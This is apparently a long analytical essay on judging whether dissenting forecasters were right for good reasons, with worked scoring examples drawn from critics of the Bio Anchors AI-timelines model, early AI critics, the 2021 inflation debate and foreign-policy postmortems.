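In an unsigned post on Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, a blogger criticizes Denrell and Fang's study for covering only a short period, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. The study counted forecasts and outcomes as extreme if they were more than 20% above or below the average prediction, and found a correlation of 0.53 between a forecaster's extreme hits and average error. The blogger thinks this correlation arises naturally from the way the study measured hits.

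The objection is partly right, because anyone who often strays far from the average forecast will correctly predict more extreme outcomes and make larger errors the rest of the time. This is also Denrell and Fang's point, which people who admire the hits tend to miss. The objection is a stronger challenge to the psychological explanation, since forecasters who strayed on purpose would produce the same correlation as forecasters who overreacted. A correlation of 0.53 also accounts for only about 28% of the variation in errors, so some bold forecasters may have been fairly accurate.

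### Telling the informed from the excitable

The argument fails when some forecasters have much better information than others. The informed forecaster in the table predicts 32% of extreme outcomes and has the smallest errors of the three. If informed forecasters and overreactors were equally common, about a third of the people who had predicted an extreme outcome would be informed.

Denrell says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of competence. Whether that is true depends on how rare expertise is, as the example of the fifty guessers shows. Denrell also accepts that success is better evidence of skill in some fields than in others. An unskilled runner will not win the Olympic 100 metres, because only skilled runners qualify, but unskilled people can get rich from trading or start-ups.

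For most people, forecasting AI in 2020 was probably more like trading, where luck strongly affects results, than sprinting, where ability mostly decides them. But an employee who had seen an unreleased language model had better information than the public, so a bold forecast from that employee would deserve more attention.

A reviewer needs the false alarms as well as the hits to tell an informed forecaster from an overreactor, because 92% of the overreactor's extreme predictions fail, compared with 31% of the informed forecaster's. The reviewer therefore has to find the predictions that nobody quotes any more.

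Probabilities also help, because a single best guess can leave out what a careful forecaster saw. Suppose the weak signal comes in at 4. The careful forecaster's best guess is 1, but they would give an outcome above 2 a 12% chance, five times the usual figure. The best guess alone would look like a failure to foresee such an outcome. If the old document also includes the probability, the reviewer can give the forecaster credit for it.

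### Bold forecasts as publicity

Forecasters may also take extreme positions to attract customers. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, model economists who all have the same information and know the true probabilities. Some customers follow forecasters' performance closely, but occasional customers go to whoever did best in the previous period, which gives the economists a reason to make forecasts that differ from most others.

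Suppose 100 economists know that growth next year has a 20% chance of being low, a 60% chance of being medium and a 20% chance of being high. Those who predict correctly divide the new customers equally. If all 100 predict medium growth, each expects 0.6% of the customers (0.6/100), while the first to switch to low growth has a 20% chance of getting all of them. Economists will keep switching until 20 predict low growth, 60 medium and 20 high. Each then expects 1% of the customers (0.2/20 = 0.6/60), so nobody gains by switching.

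Suppose 100 economists have the same evidence and all think low growth has a 20% chance, and twenty of them publicly predict it. If growth turns out to be low, a reviewer will find those twenty and may conclude that the other eighty overlooked something, even though the twenty knew nothing extra. The number of dissenters reflects how likely everyone thought the outcome was.

In an earlier version of the work, Bennett, Geoum and Laster (1997) examined twenty years of growth forecasts from the Blue Chip Economic Indicators survey. The consensus beat almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly strayed far from it. As the model predicted, they strayed further in industries where pay probably depended more on publicity.

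Most people who disagreed with Cotra weren't selling forecasts, and people in AI have sometimes had incentives to stay quiet, as some did about short timelines in 2018. When forecasters have reason to stay quiet, a bold public forecast is better evidence that they believe it, though it may still be an overreaction.

### Scoring the whole group

Reviewers usually look at old forecasts because something dramatic has happened, which is a poor way to choose what to score. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of involuntary manslaughter, though they were eventually acquitted. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use this case to introduce the problem, then demonstrate it with a simulation.

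A simulation of 10,000 outcomes compared a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information with an "extremist" whose forecasts were the same except that each was 2.5 units higher. Over all the outcomes, the average squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the ideal forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist, so a reviewer who looked only at those outcomes would prefer the extremist.

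Real data can produce the same reversal. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, the best of four models for predicting American economic growth from 1985 to 2011 fell behind a simpler model when scored only on the weakest quarters. For inflation, scoring only the extreme quarters made all four models seem better at predicting a year ahead than at predicting the current quarter, which makes little sense. Lerch and colleagues conclude that the only real remedy is to score every case.

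Scoring all of a dissenter's forecasts, not just the memorable one, can change the verdict. Suppose a crisis happens in one year out of ten. A doomsayer gives it a 50% chance every year, and another forecaster gives it 10%. In the crisis year, the doomsayer's log score is better by 2.3 bits (log₂(0.5/0.1)). In each of the nine quiet years, it is worse by 0.85 bits (log₂(0.9/0.5)), or 7.6 bits altogether. After ten years the other forecaster is 5.3 bits ahead, even though the doomsayer will get the press attention.

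Even a full list of forecasts can mislead a reviewer who groups them by what happened. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of supermarket items that sold no copies on a given day. Every sensible forecast for those items was too high, because sales can't fall below zero. If an item sells two a day on average and its sales vary randomly, it will sell none on about 14% of days, even though two was the right forecast. Tichy recommends grouping cases by the prediction instead. For AI, that means collecting everything people gave a 10% chance and checking whether about a tenth of it happened, rather than starting with the surprises and asking who gave them only 10%.

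For Bio Anchors, the reviewer should choose dissenters by a rule that doesn't depend on who was right, such as including everyone who published a numerical disagreement with Cotra's model within two years of its release. The rule has to include those who thought 2050 was too early as well as those who thought it too late, so the superforecasters who expected cheap training runs belong on the list with Kokotajlo. The reviewer then collects and scores all of each person's other dated forecasts about AI.

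Such lists exist for other subjects. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues describe how the CXO Advisory Group ranked 68 stock market forecasters on 6,582 forecasts. A review of AI forecasts should avoid that exercise's weaknesses. The ranking gave every forecast equal weight, so a trivial call counted as much as an important one, and it ignored how many forecasts each person had made. Someone with three forecasts can top such a ranking by luck far more easily than someone with 300.

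### Whether a shared theory is enough

Bezemer's twelve analysts were all concerned about debt, which makes it less likely that they were purely guessing. But it also makes their predictions less independent, so the twelve together are weaker evidence than twelve independent predictions would be.

Suppose warnings based on a debt theory are twice as common before crises as in comparable quiet periods, so that one warning doubles the odds of a crisis. Twelve such warnings, if independent, would multiply the odds by about 4,000 (2¹²). But if twelve analysts apply the same theory to the same figures, their warnings together provide little more evidence than one would.

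Bezemer didn't count false alarms. To estimate how common they were, a reviewer has to start with a theory, find everyone who used it, and list every crisis they predicted, including those that never happened. Even then, some theories can rarely be tested. Fred Harrison's 18-year property cycle predicts only five or six downturns in a century, and a theory tested so rarely can seem reliable for a long time.

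The analysts may also share a theory partly because of how Bezemer chose them. He included only people who had explained how falling house prices would lead to a recession, and many such explanations involve household debt. He would have left out someone who correctly expected a recession for an unrelated reason. The analysts' shared concern with debt is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if he had selected people only for predicting a recession.

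The people who expected transformative AI early also roughly shared the theory that larger networks trained on more data would keep improving. Its success since 2020 is impressive, but a reviewer would still have to list the wrong forecasts people drew from it, such as abilities that did not appear by the predicted date.

### Yudkowsky's earlier predictions

Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of Bio Anchors, has been making public predictions about technology since the 1990s, so others have had many to check. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, checked some of them in 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other people who had thought hard about the subject.

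Two of the examples are fairly clear misses by Yudkowsky. In 1999, aged about 20, he expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his small institute to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel also discusses Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and writing an AI that could improve itself without much computing power. Hanson emphasized computing power and accumulated knowledge more, which fits later progress better. But a fair review has to assess both men's claims, and Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand that now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky was more reasonable on some other points.

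These examples are hard to score. Yudkowsky called the 2001 date "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding, and gave no probability. If he privately gave it 80%, his log score for the miss is −2.3 bits (log₂(0.2)). If he gave it 30%, his score is about −0.5 bits. He has also disowned his early work, and may have learned a good deal since he was 21.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and wrote that a fuller review would surely give a better impression. He later explained that he had chosen the ones that came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists. Like a list of hits, a list of misses doesn't show the success rate. The examples are still useful to a reader who has heard only about Yudkowsky's successes, because they show that he also had failures.

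The main critical reply to Garfinkel was that almost anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record. The critic argued that cautious people have cleaner records largely because they never made big claims, so judging people by their misses rewards those who say little.

A reviewer can answer much of this objection by comparing each dissenter's log score with that of the consensus on the same questions. Suppose a dissenter makes ten bold claims that the consensus gives a 5% chance each, and two come true. If the dissenter gave each claim 30%, the two hits gain 5.2 bits and the eight misses lose 3.5, so the dissenter finishes 1.6 bits ahead despite being wrong about most of the claims. If the dissenter gave each claim 90%, the hits gain 8.3 bits and the misses lose 26. A mixed record is therefore compatible with good judgement, unless the forecaster was nearly certain every time. Garfinkel's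 more serious charge was that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, and the critic agreed that the case for this was good.

The two sides disagreed more about whether overconfidence matters. The critic argued that influential thinkers are most useful for showing which ideas to take seriously, and that exaggerating a probability by a factor of two rarely changes a funding decision. Another commenter replied that the differences can be much larger. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing pandemics is worth about 10,000 times less than it would be otherwise, because humanity survives AI in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, preventing pandemics loses less than half its value.

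Probabilities matter when judging whether a miss was foreseeable, because an original argument can show that a possibility was worth considering without showing that it deserved substantial probability.

Yudkowsky's early misses also make his disagreement with Bio Anchors a weaker guide to the evidence in 2020. Disagreement is informative only if the person would have said something different had the evidence been different. Someone who expected world-changing technology by 2010 might have found 2050 too late whatever the evidence was. But Yudkowsky doesn't always say "soon", since in 2022 he was trying to calm excitement about ChatGPT. His dissent deserves some weight, but much less than if he had no record of expecting things too early.

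### Short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk

The 2022 tournament allowed a test of whether accuracy on short-term questions can show a reviewer whose long-term views to trust, because the same people answered questions that have since resolved and questions about catastrophes by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

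Participants who worried about long-run risks had not forecast noticeably better or worse than those who didn't. The domain experts' better forecasts on AI benchmarks and the superforecasters' better forecasts on climate technology therefore give little support to either group's views on extinction.

The test could easily have missed a real relationship, though. Overall accuracy differed little between groups, and a few dozen questions, many about the same developments, measure individual skill poorly. A noisy measure makes any correlation look smaller. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would show up as about 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25). Even with all 169 participants, that would be borderline statistically significant.

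Skill at short-range questions also may not carry over to long-range ones. Predicting next year's benchmark score mostly requires understanding current trends, while predicting the state of the world in 2100 depends on events without close precedents. The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, and the institute plans to use them to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years view existential risk differently from those who don't.

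## Testing whether dissenters were right for the right reasons

A reviewer can check whether a dissenter's correct forecast was luck by looking at their other forecasts and at the reasons they gave for this one. The reasons are especially useful when the dissenter made only one prediction that matters. Someone who expected transformative AI before 2040 made a single claim about the date, but probably made several about what would make it arrive that soon. A reviewer can test many of those claims years before 2040.

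### Breaking a forecast into claims

The reviewer first copies each causal claim from the dissenter's original document, then works out what it implied about something measurable before the predicted date. Suppose a critic wrote in 2020 that transformative AI would come by 2035, because algorithms were improving threefold a year and developers would pay for much larger training runs. The first claim implies that by 2023 a developer could match a 2020 model with a 27th of the computation. The second implies a steep rise in the cost of the largest run. Either claim could be wrong even if the other was right. Ideally, someone who doesn't know the outcome derives these implications, because a reviewer who knows it can easily read a vague sentence as a description of what happened.

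If the critic's claims hold up, the critic identified the right mechanism. Sometimes only a general warning holds up, such as "This estimate rests on too little evidence." That can be true whether the real figure turns out higher or lower, so it is a reason to widen the estimate's range but not to move it.

A critic can also predict the correct date because two errors cancelled out. According to Epoch AI's figures, the physical computation used in the largest runs grew about 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold a year, so effective compute grew nearly 11-fold a year. A critic who had expected physical computation to grow 1.8-fold and algorithms to improve sixfold would have predicted the same total, and about the same date, despite being wrong by a factor of two on both.

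When one of a dissenter's reasons turns out to be false, the reviewer can remove it and check whether the forecast still follows from the rest. If it does, the mistake did little harm, but otherwise the dissenter was probably right by luck.

### What Yudkowsky claimed

Yudkowsky set out his objections to Bio Anchors in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), mostly as imaginary conversations with earlier forecasters and then with Open Philanthropy. Alexander noted in *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 essay on the dispute, that Yudkowsky offered few numbers, so a reviewer has to rely mainly on Yudkowsky's reasons.

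His main objection was that nobody can infer how much computation an AI needs from how much a brain uses. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. People can graph only the first. He compared Cotra's method to anchoring on the brain's energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

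The comparison goes too far. A shortage of computation held AI back, but supplying 20 watts of power was never an obstacle. Astral Codex Ten attributes much of the improvement since 2020 to giant data centres. Computation is therefore more relevant than energy, even if the brain is a poor guide to how much computation an AI needs.

Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find an approach that needed less computation. He thought they would not train a brain-sized network for trillions of rounds, as in Cotra's model. If AI came in 2040, he thought, they would build it by "some route that you don't know how to take".

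In a less famous part of the post, Yudkowsky tests Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress against history. He reasoned that if the computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years, then someone limited to methods from before the transformer, introduced in 2017, could have matched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with only about twice the computation. Someone limited to 2006 methods could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computing power of DeepMind's AlphaGo. He found both implausible, since in 2006 researchers were only starting to train networks more than a few layers deep.

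This argument deserves more credit than it usually gets, because it concerns the input that later proved most wrong and was right about the direction of the error. But both of its examples involve famous breakthroughs, which weakens it. Cotra had distinguished steady improvement from breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible, and her halving time described only steady improvement. With 2006 methods, perhaps no affordable amount of computation would have produced a professional-level Go player. If so, the Go example shows that a single yearly rate describes progress badly, but it doesn't show what the rate should have been, and Yudkowsky didn't suggest one.

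He also suspected that the existing GPT design, scaled up to brain size, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of a GPT-4. That claim has held up poorly. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, and Alexander finds that the scaling laws, which relate computation to performance, have mostly held. But nobody has run the exact experiment, because newer models also use other designs and training methods.

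One of those designs is the mixture of experts, in which only part of a large network processes each input. Yudkowsky gave it as an example of an innovation that could upset Cotra's calculation, but said he didn't expect it to succeed. Developers now use it widely, so his general warning about techniques that need less computation was better than his guess about this one.

### Whether "sooner by some route" is a sound reason

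Yudkowsky expected a more efficient approach to AI, but his view also allowed for AI before 2050 if deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, paid off quickly. Alexander thinks deep learning did pay off quickly, but in Astral Codex Ten he still gives Yudkowsky partial credit and calls the reasoning "basically on the mark". Yudkowsky had written in his 2021 post that if AI came in 2025, it might be by a route that some researchers already knew, so Alexander didn't invent the argument for him afterwards.

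As probability, the argument is sound. Let C be the chance that Cotra's route works by a given date, and N the chance that another route works by then if hers doesn't:

P(AI by that date) = C + (1 − C) × N

Bio Anchors gave about a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Suppose that each year from 2022 there was also a 2% chance of someone finding and using a new method sufficient to build it. The chance of that happening within 19 years is 32% (1 − 0.98¹⁹), which raises the total probability by 2040 to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.32, or 49%. Adding the 2% yearly chance therefore moves the median from 2052 to about 2040.

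The calculation counts the new methods twice if the model already includes them. Cotra's model had an input for algorithmic progress, and Yudkowsky's imaginary opponent asks why better methods don't belong there. Yudkowsky answers that a new approach would use computation differently, rather than make the old approach faster. His answer is fair for a large break with existing methods but weak for a modest improvement.

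The argument also depends on Cotra's route eventually working. If it would, her date is a loose upper limit, and more efficient methods should beat it; otherwise, her date could just as easily be too early. Yudkowsky doubted that it would work, and his imaginary opponent tells him that he can't have it both ways. He concedes that "there's some justice to that", then says that biological estimates reveal very little about the date and that, separately, his own model suggests Cotra's timelines are too long. Any support for an earlier date therefore has to come from his own model, which he describes much less fully than his objection to her method.

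An older case shows how the argument can fail. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's computing power. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, supercomputers reached that level in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Anyone who had reasoned in 1988 that engineers would find a way to use less computing power than biology would have expected AI even sooner. Yudkowsky himself once wore a T-shirt spray-painted "Singularity 2005". Moravec's figure was not an upper limit, because nobody knew how to turn that much computing power into a mind.

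A critic whose argument gives the right date may still have been wrong about how AI would develop. Suppose a critic had given a 15% chance that AI would arrive by 2040 through deep learning and a 35% chance that it would arrive by then through something new, while Cotra's model gave 25%, all of it through deep learning. If AI arrives by 2040 through deep learning, the critic's forecast scores one bit better than the model's on the date, but 0.7 bits worse on the date and route together. These figures are invented, since Yudkowsky gave no such split, but he deserves more credit for doubting the date than for his account of what would replace the existing approach.

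### Whether events vindicated his objection to the method

Alexander's critics think Yudkowsky deserves more than partial credit. They say his central claim was that nobody can get good numbers by combining guesses about something they don't understand, and that the miss proved him right. Multiplying rough guesses works if each is only slightly off. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, typically give an answer that is wrong by a factor of about five (2^√5). But if even one guess has no connection with reality, the answer is meaningless.

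The critics object mainly to the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms account for most of the computation. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor, which Alexander finds the most plausible, barely changes the model's dates. The critics compare this to an economist who gives a 10% chance to the Second Coming and another 10% to aliens arriving with advanced technology. The two might cancel out in the growth forecast, but a prime minister would still doubt the other 80%.

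The critics are right that cancelling out is no evidence that the anchors were any good. But the miss came mainly from the growth rates in the other half of the model. In the hand calculation, correcting them brings the date forward by about twelve years without any change to the anchors. The errors were in the part that Yudkowsky considered easier to graph and in the algorithmic input, which he criticised separately.

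The anchors can be properly tested only once transformative AI exists. Suppose it arrives in 2028 from a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, or about 6,600-fold. The run would be equivalent to 6.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods, about 4,500 times less than the medium-horizon anchor, and Yudkowsky's distrust of that anchor would look well founded. If it instead takes a run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2032, the equivalent would be 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP, very close to the anchor. For now, nobody can say that events have vindicated his objection to the method, and Alexander's impression that the anchors fit AI's progress so far is equally premature.

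Yudkowsky also argued from Platt's law, which makes no causal claim about AI. The law, named after the writer Charles Platt, holds that people always predict strong AI is thirty years away, as Cotra had. Holden Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, also from December 2021, that comparing Cotra's report to earlier forecasts did little to undermine it. Cotra's 2022 update supports Karnofsky a little, since her new median of 2040 was only 18 years away.

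### Nostalgebraist's main point and his aside

According to Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Nostalgebraist instead mainly argued that Bio Anchors added little to the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, would continue.

He was right that the model's long-range output depends heavily on how far the price of computation falls. With the price falls that Cotra assumed, the model gave a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100. If computation became only about 860 times cheaper, the chance fell to 52%, and if it never became cheaper at all, to 34%. But the difference between 34% and 78% reflects a price fall of about seven orders of magnitude, so each tenfold fall adds only about six percentage points. A defender of the report pointed out that the effect on forecasts for the next ten or twenty years was much smaller.

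The point about Moore's law does not explain the miss. Cotra's growth rate for the price of computation turned out to be her most accurate. Doubts about Moore's law are also a reason to expect AI later, while the evidence since 2020 has moved most forecasts earlier.

Nostalgebraist added, almost as an aside, that the 34% came from the algorithmic forecast, so readers who distrusted that forecast should take all the numbers with "an even bigger grain of salt". He noted that Cotra had based the forecast mainly on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander calls him "spiritually correct", because a model that seemed complicated did depend on one or two weakly supported inputs.

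Nostalgebraist's general warning was correct but modest. He called two of the four main components of Cotra's model weak, and a random pick of two would include the worst one, algorithms, half the time. He put more emphasis on the other component, and Cotra had already said that she had studied algorithms least. He also didn't say whether algorithms would improve faster or slower than she assumed. A reader who took his advice would have widened the forecast in both directions, which would have helped, but would have had no reason to move the median.

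### What Hobbhahn got right

Hobbhahn came closest to identifying the mechanism. He published *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* on 16 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's release but two years after Cotra's report. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 three months earlier, so he disagreed more with her 2020 model than with her views at the time.

His post lists ten points and changes several of the model's inputs. The last column below converts Epoch AI's growth rates into halving times.

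| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess, 2022 | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | About 0.6 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | About 2 years |
| Computation the model needs per second, relative to a brain | 10 times | 0.3 times | None yet |
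| Combined weight on the evolution and genome anchors | 20% | 4% | None yet |
| Median date | 2052 | 2036 | None yet |

Hobbhahn expected faster algorithmic progress because transformers seemed to be improving faster than the image models in Cotra's evidence, and because the usual estimates left out gains from specialised chips and the software written for them. The first reason agrees with later findings that the measured speed of progress depends heavily on the task.

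His numbers differed from Cotra's much less than his reasons did. A halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years means an improvement of 1.5 to 1.7 times a year, about the rate Cotra had found for image classifiers before she lengthened the halving time, so he had in effect undone her adjustment. On a log scale, this corrected between a fifth and a third of her error. Even the fast end of his "aggressive" estimate, a halving every year, meant only a twofold yearly improvement, well short of threefold.

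His earlier date must therefore come partly from another assumption. Using only his algorithmic rate in the hand calculation that put the medium-horizon anchor at 2044 moves the date to about 2041. Using only his figure for the computation a model needs per second, which is 32 times lower than Cotra's, moves it to 2040, or earlier if a model that computes less also has fewer parameters. Making both changes moves it to 2037, close to the median in his post. At least half the shift thus depends on a claim about brains that nobody can yet check. Without that claim, he still disagrees with Cotra in the right direction, but by only about three years.

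Hardware was the only input on which Hobbhahn was more pessimistic than Cotra, and he later conceded in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that he had probably been wrong. He had relied on chips' performance at 32-bit arithmetic, but AI developers mostly use less precise numbers and circuits designed for them, and performance there had improved faster. The mistake made his date later, so his errors weren't cancelling out. His pessimism about hardware also gives some support to his statement that he had not collected only the arguments for shorter timelines.

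His criticism of Cotra's fixed inputs was a good general warning, but how much following it would have helped depends on how wide a range she chose. In the hand calculation, the medium-horizon anchor comes within reach by 2036 only if algorithms halve the computation needed about every nine months. Suppose Cotra had used a lognormal distribution for the halving time, centred on 2.6 years. If the fast end of her 90% range had been 13 months, the quickest rate in her evidence, she would have given a halving time of nine months or less a 1% chance. If the fast end had been seven and a half months, which is about a threefold improvement a year, she would have given it a 7% chance.

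Hobbhahn's point about transformers used evidence that was partly available in 2020. His other reasons included a general impression that AI was moving faster than he had expected, which depended more on the two extra years of data.

### Dreyfus and the critics of early AI

Critics of early AI have a much longer record. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He argued that people tolerate ambiguity and notice what matters without checking every possibility, and that programs following explicit rules could do neither. He concluded that early successes on simple problems would not extend to hard ones.

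People could check the consequences of that claim long before anyone could say when human-level AI would arrive. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was likely to soon. By the late 1970s, many researchers accepted that their methods worked mainly on simplified problems in narrow areas. Muehlhauser judged Dreyfus's criticisms "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons".

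Dreyfus was often careless with language. He wrote that things were impossible for a "digital computer", when it is clear from the rest of his report that he meant a digital computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Taken literally, he was wrong, since today's language models run on digital computers. But a reviewer who insisted on the literal claim would have to reject the best critic of the period. Reading him charitably is also risky, because it is easier to be charitable to someone who turned out to be right.

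Mortimer Taube, a librarian, published a book criticising AI four years before Dreyfus. He argued that machine intelligence was incompatible with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal mathematical systems. Muehlhauser found this unpersuasive because Taube never seems to explain why the same theorem wouldn't rule out intelligence in brains. Taube and Dreyfus would both have won a bet against Herbert Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion within ten years, so only their reasons show that Dreyfus was the one worth listening to about what would happen next.

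Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave better reasons than Taube and was more precise than Dreyfus. He suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a machine in which groups of components share each function, instead of each component having its own simple job. That is a fair description of a neural network. In 1963 he added that he didn't expect spectacular results from imitating nerve cells "within the next decade or two". The mechanism and the timing can both be checked, and both hold up well, although neural networks turned out to run on fairly conventional computers.

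### The 2021 warning about inflation

The American inflation of 2021 and 2022 is a useful comparison because economists have studied its causes in detail. In February 2021, as Congress debated a $1.9 trillion relief plan, the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers warned in the *Washington Post* that it might cause inflationary pressure of a kind not seen in a generation. He reasoned that the economy was producing about $50 billion a month less than it could, while the plan would add around $150 billion a month. The 2009 stimulus had been about half as large as the shortfall it was meant to fill.

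Other economists, including Olivier Blanchard, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, raised similar concerns. They feared an overheated economy, in which employers compete for scarce workers, wages rise and prices follow. In March, Summers put the chance of a significant rise in inflation at about one in three, and divided the rest equally between healthy growth and a sharp slowdown caused by the Federal Reserve.

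Consumer prices rose 9.1% in the year to June 2022. In 2023 Blanchard and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, published *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, which used a model of wages, prices and expectations to divide the inflation among its causes. They found that most of the initial surge came from energy prices, food prices and shortages of particular goods, all of which raised prices for a given level of wages. The tight labour market contributed little at first, though its effects were growing and tended to last longer. So Blanchard helped show that the tight labour market, which he and others had worried about, was not the main cause of the initial surge.

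Summers's defenders can reasonably reply that strong demand helped cause the shortages and high commodity prices. If households spend their relief payments on more furniture than ports can handle, the model attributes the higher price to a shortage, even though the spending contributed to it. Bernanke and Blanchard accept that demand had this effect. In 2022, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco compared the United States with other rich countries and estimated that its pandemic support may have added about three percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021.

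American inflation had reached 7.5% in January 2022, before Russia invaded Ukraine, so the war cannot justify the other side's position. But inflation in the euro area later passed 10% with less stimulus, so a large surge did not require spending on the American scale, although Europe suffered a worse energy shock.

A later forecast by Summers also tests the labour-market explanation. In June 2022 he said containing inflation would take about five years of unemployment above 5%, or one year at 10%. A year later inflation had fallen to 3%, while unemployment was still below 4%. That result fits temporary shortages much better than an overheated labour market.

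Summers's original warning still holds if a reviewer removes the claim about wages, because spending three times the size of the shortfall could raise prices through shortages of goods as well as workers. He was right that demand would exceed supply, but largely wrong about how this would raise prices. That mistake mattered more in 2022, when it led him to overestimate how much unemployment it would take to bring inflation down.

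### How closely the reasons have to match

Requiring every reason to be correct would exclude most good forecasters. If a dissenter makes five independent causal claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, all five will be right only 33% of the time. The rule would also favour people who give a single vague reason over people who explain themselves fully. Hobbhahn would fail because he was wrong about hardware, a mistake he could have avoided by not mentioning it.

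Accepting any reason, on the other hand, would give credit to critics who were only lucky. A critic with no insight has about an even chance of guessing whether a forecast's date is too early or too late. If the critic must also name which of four inputs was most wrong, the chance of passing by luck falls to one in eight, so about five of 40 such critics would still pass. Requiring a correct rate, or a reason that agrees with later evidence, would remove most of those five.

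It is sensible to judge dissenters at the level of detail they chose, and to give more credit for more detail. Somebody who wrote that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed was right if they did. A dissenter who predicted threefold improvement a year was right only if the measured rate was near three, but should get more credit if it was. Arguing that the milestone would arrive sooner by some unnamed route also counts as a reason, provided that the dissenter made the argument beforehand and gave some basis for the chance of another route. It earns less credit than naming the route, because almost any early arrival would have confirmed it.

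## Deciding what a competent forecaster should have foreseen

If a dissenter was right for a good reason, a better forecast was possible. Whether the original forecaster should have made it depends on how much competence we can fairly expect, and reviewers of AI forecasts have no agreed standard for that. Scholars of foreign policy have worked on the same problem for longer, because governments often hold inquiries after a war or uprising surprises them.

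### How foreign-policy reviewers judge a surprise

Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, drew on six crises, from the Rwandan genocide of 1994 to the rise of Islamic State, and on more than 170 interviews. They first establish how surprised officials were, and only then ask whether the officials should have been. By surprise they mean that someone recognises that events contradict what they had believed. It can vary in three ways:

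| | Perfect surprise | Significant surprise | Partial surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier belief | Never considered the threat | Thought it impossible or very unlikely | Thought it possible but unlikely |
| What was surprising | The threat itself and its details | All the most important details | Some important details |
| Who was surprised | The whole government | Most analysts and decision-makers | Only some of them |

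A forecaster can be surprised without being at fault. In 2008 Western governments hesitated to believe Georgia's warning about Russian intentions, and they had some reason to, because Georgia had a reputation for "crying wolf". Reviewers also can't rely on what people later say about their own surprise. Analysts may play it down because it implies professional failure, while decision-makers may exaggerate it to excuse having done nothing.

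Ikani and colleagues then judge analysts and decision-makers separately. Analysts should be accurate, give their assessments early enough to be useful, and present them convincingly. Decision-makers should pay attention to good analysis, stay open to unwelcome claims, and accept well-supported conclusions about a threat, though they may still decide not to act. Analysts can be convincing without sounding certain. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, analysts described a one-in-three chance of success as a "fair chance", which decision-makers could easily take to mean success was likely.

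These expectations can rise or fall with the difficulty of the case, which depends on how sharply events break with the past, how fast they develop, and how much the other side hides. Experts had known for years that Tunisia and Egypt were unstable, but Ikani and colleagues consider the chain of events that followed one man's self-immolation in December 2010 impossible to forecast. The political environment can also change what should be expected, because a government dealing with several crises has less attention for a new one.

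The remaining circumstance is capacity, meaning the expertise and resources available. Many European countries had let the number of Russia specialists they employed fall after the Cold War, so their analysts had less expertise to draw on in 2014. But an organisation can also fail to use the capacity it has. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said the agency had relied on a handful of Arab leaders to learn what ordinary people were thinking and had neglected social media.

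Ikani and colleagues also use a distinction from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied intelligence failures over Iran and Iraq. His type 1 errors are wrong conclusions from sound work, while his type 2 errors could well have been avoided by better collection or analysis of information. Only type 2 errors count as modeller error. (Statisticians use similar labels for a different distinction, between false alarms and missed detections.)

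### What carries over to AI forecasts

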